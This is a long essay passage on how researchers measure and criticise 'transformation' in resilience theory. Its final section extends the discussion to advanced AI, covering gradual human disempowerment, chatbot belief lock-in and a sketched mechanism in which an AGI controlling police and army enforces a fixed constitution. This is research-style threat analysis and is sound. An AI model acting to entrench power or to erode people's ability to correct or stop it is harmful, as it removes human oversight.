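Measures of "transformability" sometimes capture pressure on the system rather than a human capacity. In *The historical trajectory of a coffee agri-food system*, Ramírez-León, Avila-Foucat and Ezzine-de-Blas (2023) calculated a "transformability potential" for each shock that had hit a coffee region in Oaxaca, Mexico, since 1980. They added a score for how much of the region the shock affected to a score for how lasting its effects were. Hurricane Pauline got 6 for each, or 12 out of a possible 24. A hurricane that permanently ruined every farm would score near the maximum, even though it might leave nobody able to plan anything new.

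Other researchers define transformative capacity by the direction of change. In *Mapping, characterisation, and analysis of initiatives with transformative capacity*, Sardão and Silva (2025) searched for alternatives to capitalism, such as degrowth and permaculture. They collected 88 cases and sorted them by whether people innovated, expanded a practice, reorganized governance or reoriented their values. Zimbabwean ranchers who turned to commercial hunting, the standard example of transformation in resilience research, would hardly qualify by this definition.

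Some indicators are also circular. In Wolfram's framework, as Castán Broto and colleagues apply it, a project earns credit if it leads to new regulation or makes a new practice normal. Those are results, and arguably parts of a transformation. An index that includes them will be correlated with transformation even if its other items have no effect. Many of the other items come from case studies of successes, which adds selection bias.

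### A study that could settle the question

To test whether an index works, researchers would have to score regions first and then wait to see which transform. Lisa Smith and Timothy Frankenberger came fairly close in northern Bangladesh, with household data from before and after severe floods in 2014. Households with higher levels of several capacities lost less food security. But a family could keep eating well without changing how it lived, so the study tested resilience rather than transformative capacity.

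A proper test of the index might start with 200 regions whose main livelihood is in trouble, because people elsewhere have little reason to transform. The researchers would choose the regions by a fixed rule, not by how promising they looked. Before scoring them, they would publish what would count as a transformation in each place, as Cumming and colleagues recommend for system identity. Two teams would score every region separately. If their scores differed widely, the index would have failed, and the researchers would not need to wait to see which regions transformed.

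The researchers would need to repeat the scoring every few years, because a crisis can change the indicators themselves. *A network perspective of human–nature interactions in dynamic and fast-changing landscapes* describes a fishing community in Papua New Guinea where coral cover fell from 41 to 12 percent between 2002 and 2018, while the population grew by half. Between 2016 and 2018 alone, the islanders' social networks became more tightly knit. The researchers would also have to record shocks, subsidies and failed attempts. After 15 years, judges who had not seen the scores would decide which regions had stayed the same, adapted or transformed, and whether the people there had chosen the change.

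The study has to be large because transformation is rare. Suppose 20 percent of high-scoring regions transform but only 5 percent of low-scoring ones. With 20 regions in each group, 4 high-scoring regions and 1 low-scoring region would transform, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. With 100 regions in each group, the counts would be 20 and 5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in a hundred.

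The index would also have to predict transformation better than simple facts such as average income or the loss of a subsidy. If high-scoring regions adapted more often than others but did not transform more often, the index would be measuring general competence. Even a successful prediction would not prove that raising a region's score helps it transform. Testing this would require funders to choose at random which places to support, which is more realistic for villages than for whole regions.

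Karamoja might be a good place for a smaller version. Herders on the Kenyan and Ugandan sides make their living in similar ways but face different rules for managing land and water. Researchers could match villages with similar scores across the border and see whether those under one government change their way of life more often.

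## Objections to transformation as a goal

Anyone who builds an index of transformative capacity assumes that more of it is better. Critics have challenged that assumption. Some object that "transformation" has no settled meaning, and others worry about what governments and companies do in its name.

### A word that excludes little

*The Dark Side of Transformation* (Blythe, Silver and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of how widely people use the word "transformation". Antigua and Barbuda has a Ministry of Social Transformation. The African Union expects shipping, fishing and deep-sea mining to contribute to "continental transformation". Some researchers mean a change as large as the move from hunting and gathering to farming. *Reflecting on the Anthropocene* gives another example, an article that classed geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the Earth's processes, as transformative,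 although many people see it as a way to carry on as before.

Feola (2015), in *Societal transformation in response to global environmental change*, reviewed the literature and found that scholars often use "transformation" "merely as a metaphor". When they use it more precisely, they mostly draw on one of eight concepts. Researchers seeking solutions tend to choose concepts in which people deliberately transform a society toward a prescribed outcome, while those seeking to describe and explain tend to choose concepts in which change emerges without a prescribed outcome. Sardão and Silva explain that solution-oriented researchers can stretch a concept to fit the views of the people they work with, but analytical researchers need precise definitions to compare cases.

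Suppose a mine closes and most of the town leaves. An analytical researcher may call this a transformation, while a solution-oriented one may reserve the word for the solar cooperative that forty former miners start the following year. Either usage is defensible, but it is a mistake to cite the first kind of case as evidence that the second is achievable. In *Transforming transformation*, Kelman (2016) complains that some definitions are almost mutually exclusive, and that the demand for transformation comes from people who have focused almost exclusively on climate change.

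The best defence of using "transformation" loosely is that it lets people who disagree about details work together, and Blythe and colleagues accept that varied interpretations can encourage creativity. This looseness is useful for campaigning but not for evaluation, for which stricter definitions exist. The 2004 criterion, which requires new state variables, excludes many changes, although the result depends partly on who chooses the variables.

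### Five risks and some replies

Blythe and colleagues do not oppose transformation. They describe five risks that arise when people present it as inevitable or as having no politics.

Making transformation a goal may put the burden of change on the wrong people. In 2011 the British government's Foresight project called migration a "transformational" adaptation and, in many cases, an extremely effective way to build resilience. Kates and colleagues likewise advised "vulnerable parties" to consider transforming before disaster struck. Blythe and colleagues object that such advice shifts responsibility from those who caused the damage to those who suffer it. An eroding village may have to move no matter who is to blame, but that doesn't settle who should pay, and moving can itself do harm. The criticism is fair when a plan assigns duties only to the village.

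Radical language can also hide business as usual. Jacob Zuma made "radical economic transformation" central to his last years as South Africa's president. Haroon Bhorat and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a power elite was using the phrase to hide its own enrichment. Corrupt politicians can misuse any popular goal, so this is a weak argument against changing a very unequal economy, but it is a good reason to check where the money goes. Well-meaning projects need the same check. "Blue carbon" schemes pay to protect mangroves for the carbon they store, but the World Forum of Fisher Peoples calls them a "false solution" that undermines fishers' rights.

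A third danger is treating the public as if everyone gained and lost alike. Eko Atlantic is a new city district that developers are building on land reclaimed from the sea at Lagos, Nigeria. Its supporters present it as an adaptation that benefits everyone, but Idowu Ajibade found that it would redistribute risk in ways that further marginalize some groups. People may also disagree about what the problem is. When translators rendered "climate change" in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, they left out any reference to pollution or human causes. According to Emilie Cameron and colleagues, this encouraged Inuit to adapt bit by bit, whereas their own traditions would put more weight on restitution and healing. Supporters of transformation can answer that the present system also distributes harm unequally. A fair comparison therefore has to include the losses from keeping that system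 as well as those from changing it.

Talk of transformation can also leave no room for people to refuse it. Pacific island nations have used global forums to reject relocation and demand that the big emitters change instead. After Hurricane Katrina, the New Orleans lawyer Tracie Washington put up posters asking officials to stop calling residents resilient, because the praise meant "you can do something else to me". But powerful interests also resist change. Blythe and colleagues note that British coal, gas and nuclear interests have resisted renewable energy, so it matters who is resisting and what they stand to lose.

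The last risk is that neglecting politics makes the transformation illegitimate. The reef rezoning is a mild example, since the Authority's small information sessions made it harder for opponents to find one another. The Authority could reply that parliament had the final say, a defense that an unelected shadow network would not have.

These criticisms come partly from inside the field. Blythe and colleagues include Michele-Lee Moore, who led the 2014 framework for judging transformations, and Tiffany Morrison, who studied the weakening of the reef's governance. Antadze and McGowan (2023), in *Recognizing the Dark Side of Sustainability Transitions*, re-examined one of their own earlier papers with the same concerns in mind. But Blythe and colleagues reviewed literature and did not count cases, so their examples show that each harm can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

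### Radical language and familiar projects

Westman and Castán Broto (2022), in *Urban Transformations to Keep All the Same*, make the stronger claim that some academic ideas act like ivy, which grows over a solid structure until it hides and sometimes destroys it. An "ivy discourse" starts from a radical demand, then covers it with conventional research and policy. They name three ways this happens in work on cities.

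- Researchers define urban transformation by topics they already study, such as energy, water, waste and transport. Refugees, displaced people and violence are largely missing.
- They attach it to existing ideas of progress. Studies present clusters of green firms and exportable technology as drivers of transformation, and rarely question economic growth or concentrated wealth.
- They rely on established authorities. Most theories come from Europe and North America, and an earlier review found that six of the seven approaches in the field belonged to traditional academic disciplines.

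Vanesa Castán Broto also led the study of 400 city projects, in which only 6 percent showed evidence of experiments with disruptive solutions. That count supports the suspicion better than the 2022 paper does, because the paper uses no new data and a different selection of examples might weaken its thesis. The paper itself cites exceptions, including research on racial segregation in Cape Town.

A reading of the literature cannot show that the language of transformation prevented anything, either. Cities were laying pipes and improving buses long before anyone called this transformation, and they might have done no more for refugees if the word had never become popular. Westman and Castán Broto also judge how radical a change is by the standards of feminist and decolonial scholarship, which focuses on patriarchy and the legacy of colonial rule. By those standards, a city that stopped burning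 fossil fuels but did nothing about its slums would have changed little, which a slum resident might accept but a climate scientist would not.

Some critics concede that people can reclaim an appropriated concept for progressive ends. Vogel and O'Brien (2021), in *Getting to the heart of transformation*, also worry that the concept could become "an alibi for superficial interventions", but they keep the term and call for deeper change.

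### Societies described as systems

The terms of resilience theory may mislead. In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Lennart Olsson and colleagues (2015) argue that its core concepts, such as function, feedback, equilibrium and self-organization, cause friction with the social sciences. (Per Olsson, who developed the three-phase model, is a different researcher.) One problem is *functionalism*, the habit of explaining an institution by what it does for the whole society. Unlike a heart, which serves a body that lives or dies as one, a rental market has no single function, since a rise in rents that helps landlords may drive out tenants. If an analyst says that a town "reorganized" after a flood, readers may not learn that landlords evicted tenants.

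Abel and colleagues responded in 2016, drawing on their work in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin. They had used systems thinking with farmers, Indigenous people and conservationists, and found the concepts of thresholds and feedbacks helpful. They said that nobody should or could impose the approach on unwilling groups. Their scheme also allows for conflict, because each group draws up its own pathway before negotiating with the others.

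Their experience is relevant, but they are practitioners reporting on their own method, and a concept can help people plan even if it describes their society badly. One passage in the same paper supports the critics. Abel and colleagues note that, under resilience theory, it is better to let some small systems collapse if a larger one could not persist otherwise. They write that applying this to the farms, businesses and households of whole irrigation regions would do enormous social harm, but they expect the benefits to later generations to justify it. They may be right. Yet calling these regions "systems" does not show why those households should bear the harm, and it can make a contestable moral judgment sound like a finding in ecology.

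A better defense is to limit where the concepts apply. Salty groundwater within 2 meters of the surface damages crops whatever the residents want, so an analyst can use that threshold without assuming that they share a purpose. But a phrase like "the region's identity" implies a shared purpose, so an analyst who uses one should say which residents defined that identity.

### The case for piecemeal reform

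In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds a society according to a blueprint, and for *piecemeal engineering*, which attacks one evil at a time. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which measure caused which result, and it will probably need to silence complaints to complete its plan. Popper also thought that people could more easily agree on what was making them miserable than on an ideal society.

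In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how Tanzania's government moved at least five million rural people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976, often by force. Many ended up far from their fields, on land they did not know. Drawing on this and other cases, Scott recommended small steps, reversible where possible, and plans that leave room for surprises and for people's own inventiveness. *Drivers of sustainability transformations* similarly argues from systems theory that long-term schemes seldom evolve as planned because nobody can anticipate all the interactions.

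Scott attributed the worst disasters to a combination of a simplified official picture of society, great confidence in planning, a state willing to use coercion, and a public too weak to resist. The Lowveld ranchers who formed wildlife conservancies had nothing like a state's power to coerce. The record is therefore stronger evidence against transformation by force than against large changes that the people affected can refuse.

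Small steps can also fail, as the lake equation shows. With *b* at 0.52, suppose a clear lake receives an inflow of 0.05 and the district lets farmers add 0.005 at a time. After four increases, the phosphorus has risen from 0.13 to 0.24 and the water is still clear. The fifth takes the inflow to 0.075, and the phosphorus climbs to about 1.44. The lake then stays murky even if the district undoes that last increase, although each step had looked small and reversible.

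Restoring the clear lake is just as awkward. If the district starts with a murky lake at an inflow of 0.05 and cuts the inflow by 0.005 at a time, the first six cuts lower the phosphorus only from 1.31 to 1.00, and the seventh clears the lake. A council that judged each cut by its visible effect might well give up after the third.

But this argument works only if people know roughly where the threshold is. A supporter of piecemeal reform could fairly point to the Goulburn-Broken catchment, where the supposed tree-cover threshold proved to be a poor guide, while routine borehole measurements proved to be a good one.

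The two positions are closer than they first appear. Popper later wrote that they differ less in the scale of the change than in caution and readiness for surprises. Abel and colleagues expect a pathway to alternate between incremental and transformational change, and *What is equitable resilience?* cites the view that a set of incremental improvements can transform a system from within. A region can aim for a very different future and still test each part of it, but it cannot always wait for each test to succeed before preparing the next step.

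### The IPBES assessment

The fullest official case for transformation comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. In December 2024, its member governments approved the summary of an assessment on transformative change, which it defines as "fundamental, system-wide shifts in views, structures and practices". Views are ways of thinking and seeing, structures are ways of organizing and governing, and practices are ways of behaving. A new law that did not change people's values and habits would therefore not meet this definition.

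The assessment traces the loss of nature to three underlying causes: people's disconnection from and domination over nature and other people, the concentration of power and wealth, and the priority given to short-term, individual and material gains. It recommends conserving and restoring places that matter to people and nature, and changing the sectors that do the most damage, including farming, fishing, forestry, mining and fossil fuels. It also calls for economic reform, more inclusive and accountable government, and a shift in values. Its economic targets include public subsidies to sectors that drive nature's decline, which it estimates totaled between $1.4 trillion and $3.3 trillion in 2022.

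The IPBES assessment includes equity in its diagnosis and among its guiding principles, alongside pluralism, respectful relationships with nature, and learning. This answers the complaint that such documents ignore power, but it does less to protect any particular group, because IPBES offers governments options and does not prescribe policy. Each government still has to decide which fishing fleet loses its subsidy and what its crews live on afterward. The assessment also cites hundreds of case studies as encouraging, such as community forestry in Nepal, but its experts looked for initiatives with transformative potential, so the collection has the usual selection bias.

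Karen O'Brien, who warned in 2021 that talk of transformation could become an alibi for business as usual, co-chaired the assessment, so its leaders knew of the risk. Governments approved a text that blames concentrated wealth and criticizes subsidies that many of them kept paying. Westman and Castán Broto could cite this as an example of "ivy" discourse, in which the language of transformation covers for the status quo, but campaigners could also use the text to press the governments that approved it.

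In their 2025 review, Sardão and Silva accept only alternatives to capitalism, so a greener version of the present economy would not qualify. They add that the alternatives need not be new, since some Indigenous peoples already live with little material consumption. Experts on Biesbroek and colleagues' 2026 panel were split over power, which suggests that specialists dispute the IPBES assessment's diagnosis more than its approval implies. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave IPBES along with dozens of other international bodies. Although the decision was not a response to the assessment, a program that relies on governments to reduce concentrated power has to account for those that withdraw.

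### Tests for a claim of transformation

Someone who claims that a project is transformative, or should be, could escape most of these objections by answering five questions.

1. What result would not count as a transformation, and did anyone write this down beforehand?
2. Which rights, budgets or decisions have changed hands?
3. Who loses, who compensates them, and do those who caused the problem pay a share?
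4. Can the people affected refuse or alter the plan, and what happened to those who tried?
5. Why would a smaller or more reversible step not do? If the answer is a threshold, how good is the evidence for it, and what finding would make the planners stop?

The wildlife conservancies of the Lowveld do well on the second question because the ranchers pooled their decisions, and on the fifth because of earlier trials. They do badly on the third because neighboring communal farmers gained so little. The later resettlement on the Shashe-Limpopo ranches changed rights far more, and in favor of people who needed land, but it fails the fifth question because the government did not first test whether a few families could live on such small plots.

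## Correcting civilizational mistakes under advanced AI

When the resettlement of Zimbabwe's Shashe-Limpopo ranches failed, people elsewhere could still send food, take in those who left and learn from what had happened. A whole civilization that goes wrong has no outsiders to help it or learn from its failure. Some researchers fear that advanced AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human abilities, could lead to a mistake on that scale and make it very hard to correct.

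Resilience theory comes from the study of lakes, rangelands, forests and river catchments. Nobody has tested it on a civilization, and the main writings on AI and society don't use its distinction between adaptability and transformability. Any conclusion that combines resilience theory with those writings is an extrapolation. That includes the sorting of mistakes into settings, institutions and values, and the proposal that some institutions should last so that others can change.

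### Settings, institutions and values

Some mistakes can be corrected within existing institutions, for example by raising a tax rate. Others require new institutions, such as a different way of choosing a government. The hardest to correct involve the values by which people recognize mistakes. A society that considers slavery natural will not see it as an error, however well its courts and parliament work. In 2009, Claudia Pahl-Wostl made a similar distinction for water management, called *triple-loop learning*, in which people refine their actions, then question the assumptions behind them, and finally question the underlying values.

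Changing a setting is clearly adapting. Under the 2004 criterion, introducing new institutions or values may be either adapting or transforming, depending on whether describing the system requires new state variables. A country that changes its voting system has probably adapted.

It also matters whether people can undo a change in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the legal right to stop an AI system from the practical ability to do so. A hospital may be entitled to turn off the software that schedules its operations, but if nobody can still do the scheduling, turning it off could cost lives. Fallback systems, rehearsed procedures and staff who keep their skills make stopping safer.

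Suppose a society needs eight years to notice a mistake, agree on a remedy and carry it out, but within five years loses the skills the remedy requires. The mistake is then irreversible in practice, even though every step was possible at the start.

### An economy that no longer needs most workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed example of such a mistake. It describes an economy in which AI replaces most human labor and governments come to depend less on their citizens. Labor's share of US output is a natural starting point because it has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. The other numbers here are invented.

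| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 180 |
| Government revenue at a 30 percent tax | 30 | 60 |
| Share of that revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

If the only mistake is that workers have become poor, a new policy setting can correct it. Their pay after tax has fallen from 42 to 14, a loss of 28, while the government has gained 30. The government can therefore replace everything they lost without raising the tax rate.

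The payments do not restore the workers' bargaining power. Before AI, a general strike would have cut off 60 percent of the government's revenue directly, and much of the rest once the factories stopped. Now it would cut off 10 percent, and the factories would keep running. The workers also get two-thirds of their income from the government they might want to oppose. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution solves an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. Correcting this requires an institution that gives citizens power independent of their work.

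After a generation or two, people might no longer recognize the mistake. They might see the payments as a gift, or elections as a ritual because AI advisers draft the laws. Someone from the earlier society would be appalled, but people in the later one would need to be persuaded that they had lost anything.

| What must change | In this economy | What could prevent it | Rough guess at the time needed |
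|---|---|---|---|
| A setting | Larger payments to former workers | Lobbying by the owners of AI | Months to a few years |
| An institution | Citizens' power that does not rest on their labor | A government that no longer needs their consent | Years to decades |
| Values | The expectation that people govern themselves | Too few people who remember or want it | A generation or more |

This country has arguably already transformed by the 2004 criterion, because explaining its economy now requires new variables, such as how many AI systems are at work and who owns them. Nobody set out to cause this transformation. Bringing back the old jobs might be neither possible nor desirable, so correcting the mistake could require a second, deliberate transformation.

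Optimists dispute this premise. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they expect that AI will automate parts of jobs, that displacement will stay tolerable, and that workers will retrain as they did after earlier waves of automation. If they are right, wages will remain a large part of the economy and adjusting the existing system may be enough. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, but AI may eventually do those too.

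### The case for adjustment

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced AI is hard to contain because a given system becomes cheaper to build over time. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organizations become able to build a system, controlling who builds and uses it becomes less practical. Governments therefore also need to reduce the harm a system does once people have it, which the paper calls adaptation.

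Bernardi and colleagues sort measures against harm from AI by when each takes effect. For AI systems that make important decisions, a government could restrict automation in high-stakes fields until the systems prove trustworthy. It could require a person to approve each decision, which limits harm if the systems are used anyway. And it could take a harmful system out of use, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. Society then repeats a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this "resilience", although resilience researchers would more likely call it adaptability.

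Some of these measures are substantial. Adaptation in this sense includes any social change that reduces harm from a given level of AI, so a new institution could qualify. Bernardi and colleagues mention the possibility of paying people who lose their jobs more than they used to earn. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the remedy for a gradual loss of control in how society uses AI and meets people's needs, because no single AI system causes the problem.

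An important practical advantage of adjustment is that people can begin without agreeing on what a good AI civilization would look like. Adjustment also has precedents in Britain, where pedestrian deaths and smoking rates rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and public campaigns.

The smoking example also shows the weakness of the argument, because governments took decades to act after the harm was well understood. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may raise problems faster than society can respond, and that some damage may become permanent if left unchecked even temporarily. In their example, mass unemployment could cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

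*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the amount of text its models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax itself is only an adjustable setting, but passing it depends on an institution that still responds to voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporate body for AI agents, is more confident about such institutions. It answers the worry about human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will probably keep that power in law, but the economic example concerns what happens when a government can ignore the result with few consequences.

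### The case for deeper change

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep large institutions serving them in two ways. They do so explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and making laws, and implicitly because economies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. People rarely notice this implicit influence because every society so far has had it.

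Competition would erode human control. A company that requires human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its army human may fall behind its rivals. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, society as a whole could stop serving most people. Making each system obey its owner, the aim of much AI safety research, would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

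For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard human-oversight rules, taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership mostly as stopgaps. The more these rules reduce profits, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that advocate for individuals' interests, and better forecasting, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. In the terms of resilience theory, they are in the same position as the researchers who advised the Goulburn-Broken region in 2009, with a strong case that the present system may become untenable but no prepared alternative.

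Their main evidence about governments comes from *rentier states*, which live off oil or other natural resources, depend less on taxing their people, and are often less answerable to them. Norway is an exception, having remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still taxes wages heavily. The comparison suggests that institutions have a better chance if people build them before the new revenue arrives.

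Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. Historians of technology have described an invention as creating options that people may decline. In Germany's energy transition, for example, the movement against nuclear power helped bring into government a party that rewrote energy law.

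The criticism is fair about how smooth the scenario is, but it leaves out part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another, and answer that companies can use money to influence politics just as governments can use law to restrain companies. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Protest works best while the government still needs the protesters, so Jedlička's objection is a better argument for acting early than for expecting the problem to solve itself.

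### How AI could make a mistake last

Bad governments have usually ended eventually because leaders die, heirs disagree, armies mutiny or foreign powers intervene. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that AI could remove these causes of change. The essay builds on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The 2022 paper defines a feature of society as locked in when its long-run future had been open but the range of likely outcomes has shrunk sharply.

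In one proposed mechanism for entrenching a constitution, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and adopt the goal of enforcing it. The power gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. The mechanism would work equally well whether the constitution protected free elections or a dictator's family.

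MacAskill adds that a short hold on power could grow into a long one. A regime that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. This depends on the periods getting longer. A regime with a 90 percent chance of surviving each period has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten in a row. Ten periods of 10 years add up to a century, but if the first lasts 10 years and each one after it is twice as long as the one before, they add up to more than 10,000 years.

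The traditional objection is that the effects of any decision wash out over time. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He expects surprises to become rarer as AI improves forecasting and fewer inventions remain to be made. Resilience theory gives reason to doubt this. A system that has optimized its defenses against known threats tends to be fragile against unknown ones, and a constitution whose guardians cannot change their goals would be a very rigid controller. Both arguments are extrapolations, since no civilization has ever been free of surprises. The mechanism also assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody has shown is possible.

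Beliefs could become locked in even if no dictator imposes them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them with authority, and then learn from people who now hold them more firmly. Each side treats its own views, repeated back by the other, as if they were independent evidence.

In their mathematical model, *n* people each gather their own noisy evidence about some fact and also consult one AI. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂, where 1 means full trust. The outcome depends on one product:

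n · λ₁ · λ₂

If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. In a group of 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 on each side are enough to cause this.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four controversial topics. The authority only summarized what the 100 already believed. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on every topic. But language models are a poor substitute for people, and the simulated people received no outside information, so the simulation mainly shows that this feedback loop is possible.

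The researchers then examined more than 700,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older chatbot models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when an updated version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures also pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. For example, people may have started using the new versions for different tasks.

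### Institutions that last so that other things can change

One answer to these dangers is to apply adaptability and transformability at different levels. A civilization would keep a small set of institutions that find and correct errors, such as elections, independent courts, a free press and honest statistics, and let people transform almost everything those institutions govern. This extends to a whole civilization the idea that change at one scale can support resilience at another.

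In the example economy, taxes, the ownership of AI companies and the list of decisions that machines may make could all change many times, but citizens would have to keep the ability to dismiss their government. Their labor no longer supports that ability, so something else must. Each citizen might own shares in the AI economy that the state cannot cancel, or the law might require people to fill a fixed part of the police and the army, so that someone can still refuse an order. These are illustrations, and each could fail. For example, a government that commands the remaining force could cancel the shares anyway.

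The idea has only modest support in resilience research. The best example is that the Goulburn-Broken authorities could replace a mistaken theory of the groundwater while keeping the boreholes that had revealed the danger.

The answer works less well for mistaken values, because judges and voters apply the standards they already hold. MacAskill cites the US Constitution as an institution that has preserved liberal values for more than two centuries. Yet it also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of enslaved people, and slavery itself ended only after a civil war. For decades, a working procedure for correcting errors protected slavery, one of the worst of them. A free press and the right to dissent at least let abolitionists argue their case, although several southern states suppressed abolitionist speech.

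### With no larger system to help

Seeds from the surrounding forest can restore a burned patch, but a civilization that covers the Earth has no outside source of recovery. MacAskill's Forethought essay makes the related point that world institutions would have no outside rival whose success might shame or force them into changing.

Help would have to come from parts of the civilization that are separate enough not to make the same mistake together. In the model of beliefs, with 100 people, one AI and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44 and the group locks in a falsehood. If four unconnected AIs serve 25 people each, the product for each group is 0.36, and all four groups find the truth. Huffaker's barriers protected the mites in the same way.

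Real chatbots are harder to separate because companies train them on much the same text, some of it written by other chatbots. People may also trust an AI more if it serves only their own group. With weights of 0.25, four groups of 25 would each have a product above 1, and each could lock in a different falsehood.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country which forgoes some uses of AI to protect its citizens' influence may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. The countries that offer the most useful examples of another way to live would then have the least power in the world, and might give up the attempt. International agreements could protect them, but a body would have to enforce those agreements, and there would be no larger system to correct that body's mistakes.

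This seems the more serious of the two problems with the nested answer. Diversity can supply alternatives, but there may be no one strong enough to bring them to a civilization that has stopped looking for them.

### When easy change does harm

The other problem is that whatever makes good transformation easy does the same for bad transformation. Shadow networks, windows of opportunity and determined leaders also help would-be dictators. If a bare majority can redesign the economy in a year, it can also hand the courts to an AI system that the ruling party controls.

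A partial solution is to make a change harder to approve the harder it would be to undo. A city could use an ordinary vote to let AI assess its taxes for a year while the human assessors stayed employed and kept practicing. Dismissing the assessors for good would require a larger majority, a second vote after an election, and proof that the city could hire and train replacements.

Opponents can call any reform irreversible, and this rule's high barrier then protects the present system, including its injustices. The rule can also fail to prevent harm that builds up through many small steps, as when a district lets farmers add a little more phosphorus to a clear lake each year. Similarly, each office in a city could hand its work to AI because other offices still have experienced staff, until none do. The rule would need a limit on the total, such as a minimum number of people in every essential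 profession who could take over from AI, as well as a test for each step.

If AI can create an emergency within days, a government that must wait for two votes may have to choose between obeying its own rules and acting in time. Temporary emergency powers are the usual compromise, but governments have often kept them after the emergency ended.

### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, politics and culture, and Qiu and colleagues propose tracking diversity of ideas for early signs of lock-in. The table adds three measures: household income after taxes and payments, the share of government revenue that comes from wages, and how long services can run without AI.

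| What people want to know | Possible indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is a setting wrong? | Labor's share of output, and household income after taxes and payments | The labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Are institutions losing touch with citizens? | Share of government revenue from wages, and share of major business decisions that AI makes | Companies would have to report honestly, and nobody knows a danger level |
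| Are values narrowing? | Variety of ideas in what people write, and share of popular culture that people create | Variety also falls when people abandon a false belief for good reasons |
| Could people still go back? | How long hospitals, banks and power grids can run without AI | Realistic drills are expensive and may be dangerous |

There is only one civilization, so no one can validate these indicators the way researchers could test an index of transformative capacity, by scoring 200 regions and waiting to see what happens to them. Countries are a partial substitute, since some will adopt AI sooner than others, but they trade with and copy one another, so they are not independent cases.

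The indicators can also move in opposite directions. In the example economy, if the government hands out everything it gained, household income after payments is slightly higher than before, but the share of government revenue that comes from wages has collapsed. Someone who watched only living standards would conclude that the transition had gone well.

Drills are probably the most informative of these measures because they test reversibility directly. A city that switches off its AI tax assessor for a week each year learns whether its staff can still do the work and keeps them in practice. If the week goes badly, the city finds out while it still employs people who remember how to do the work.
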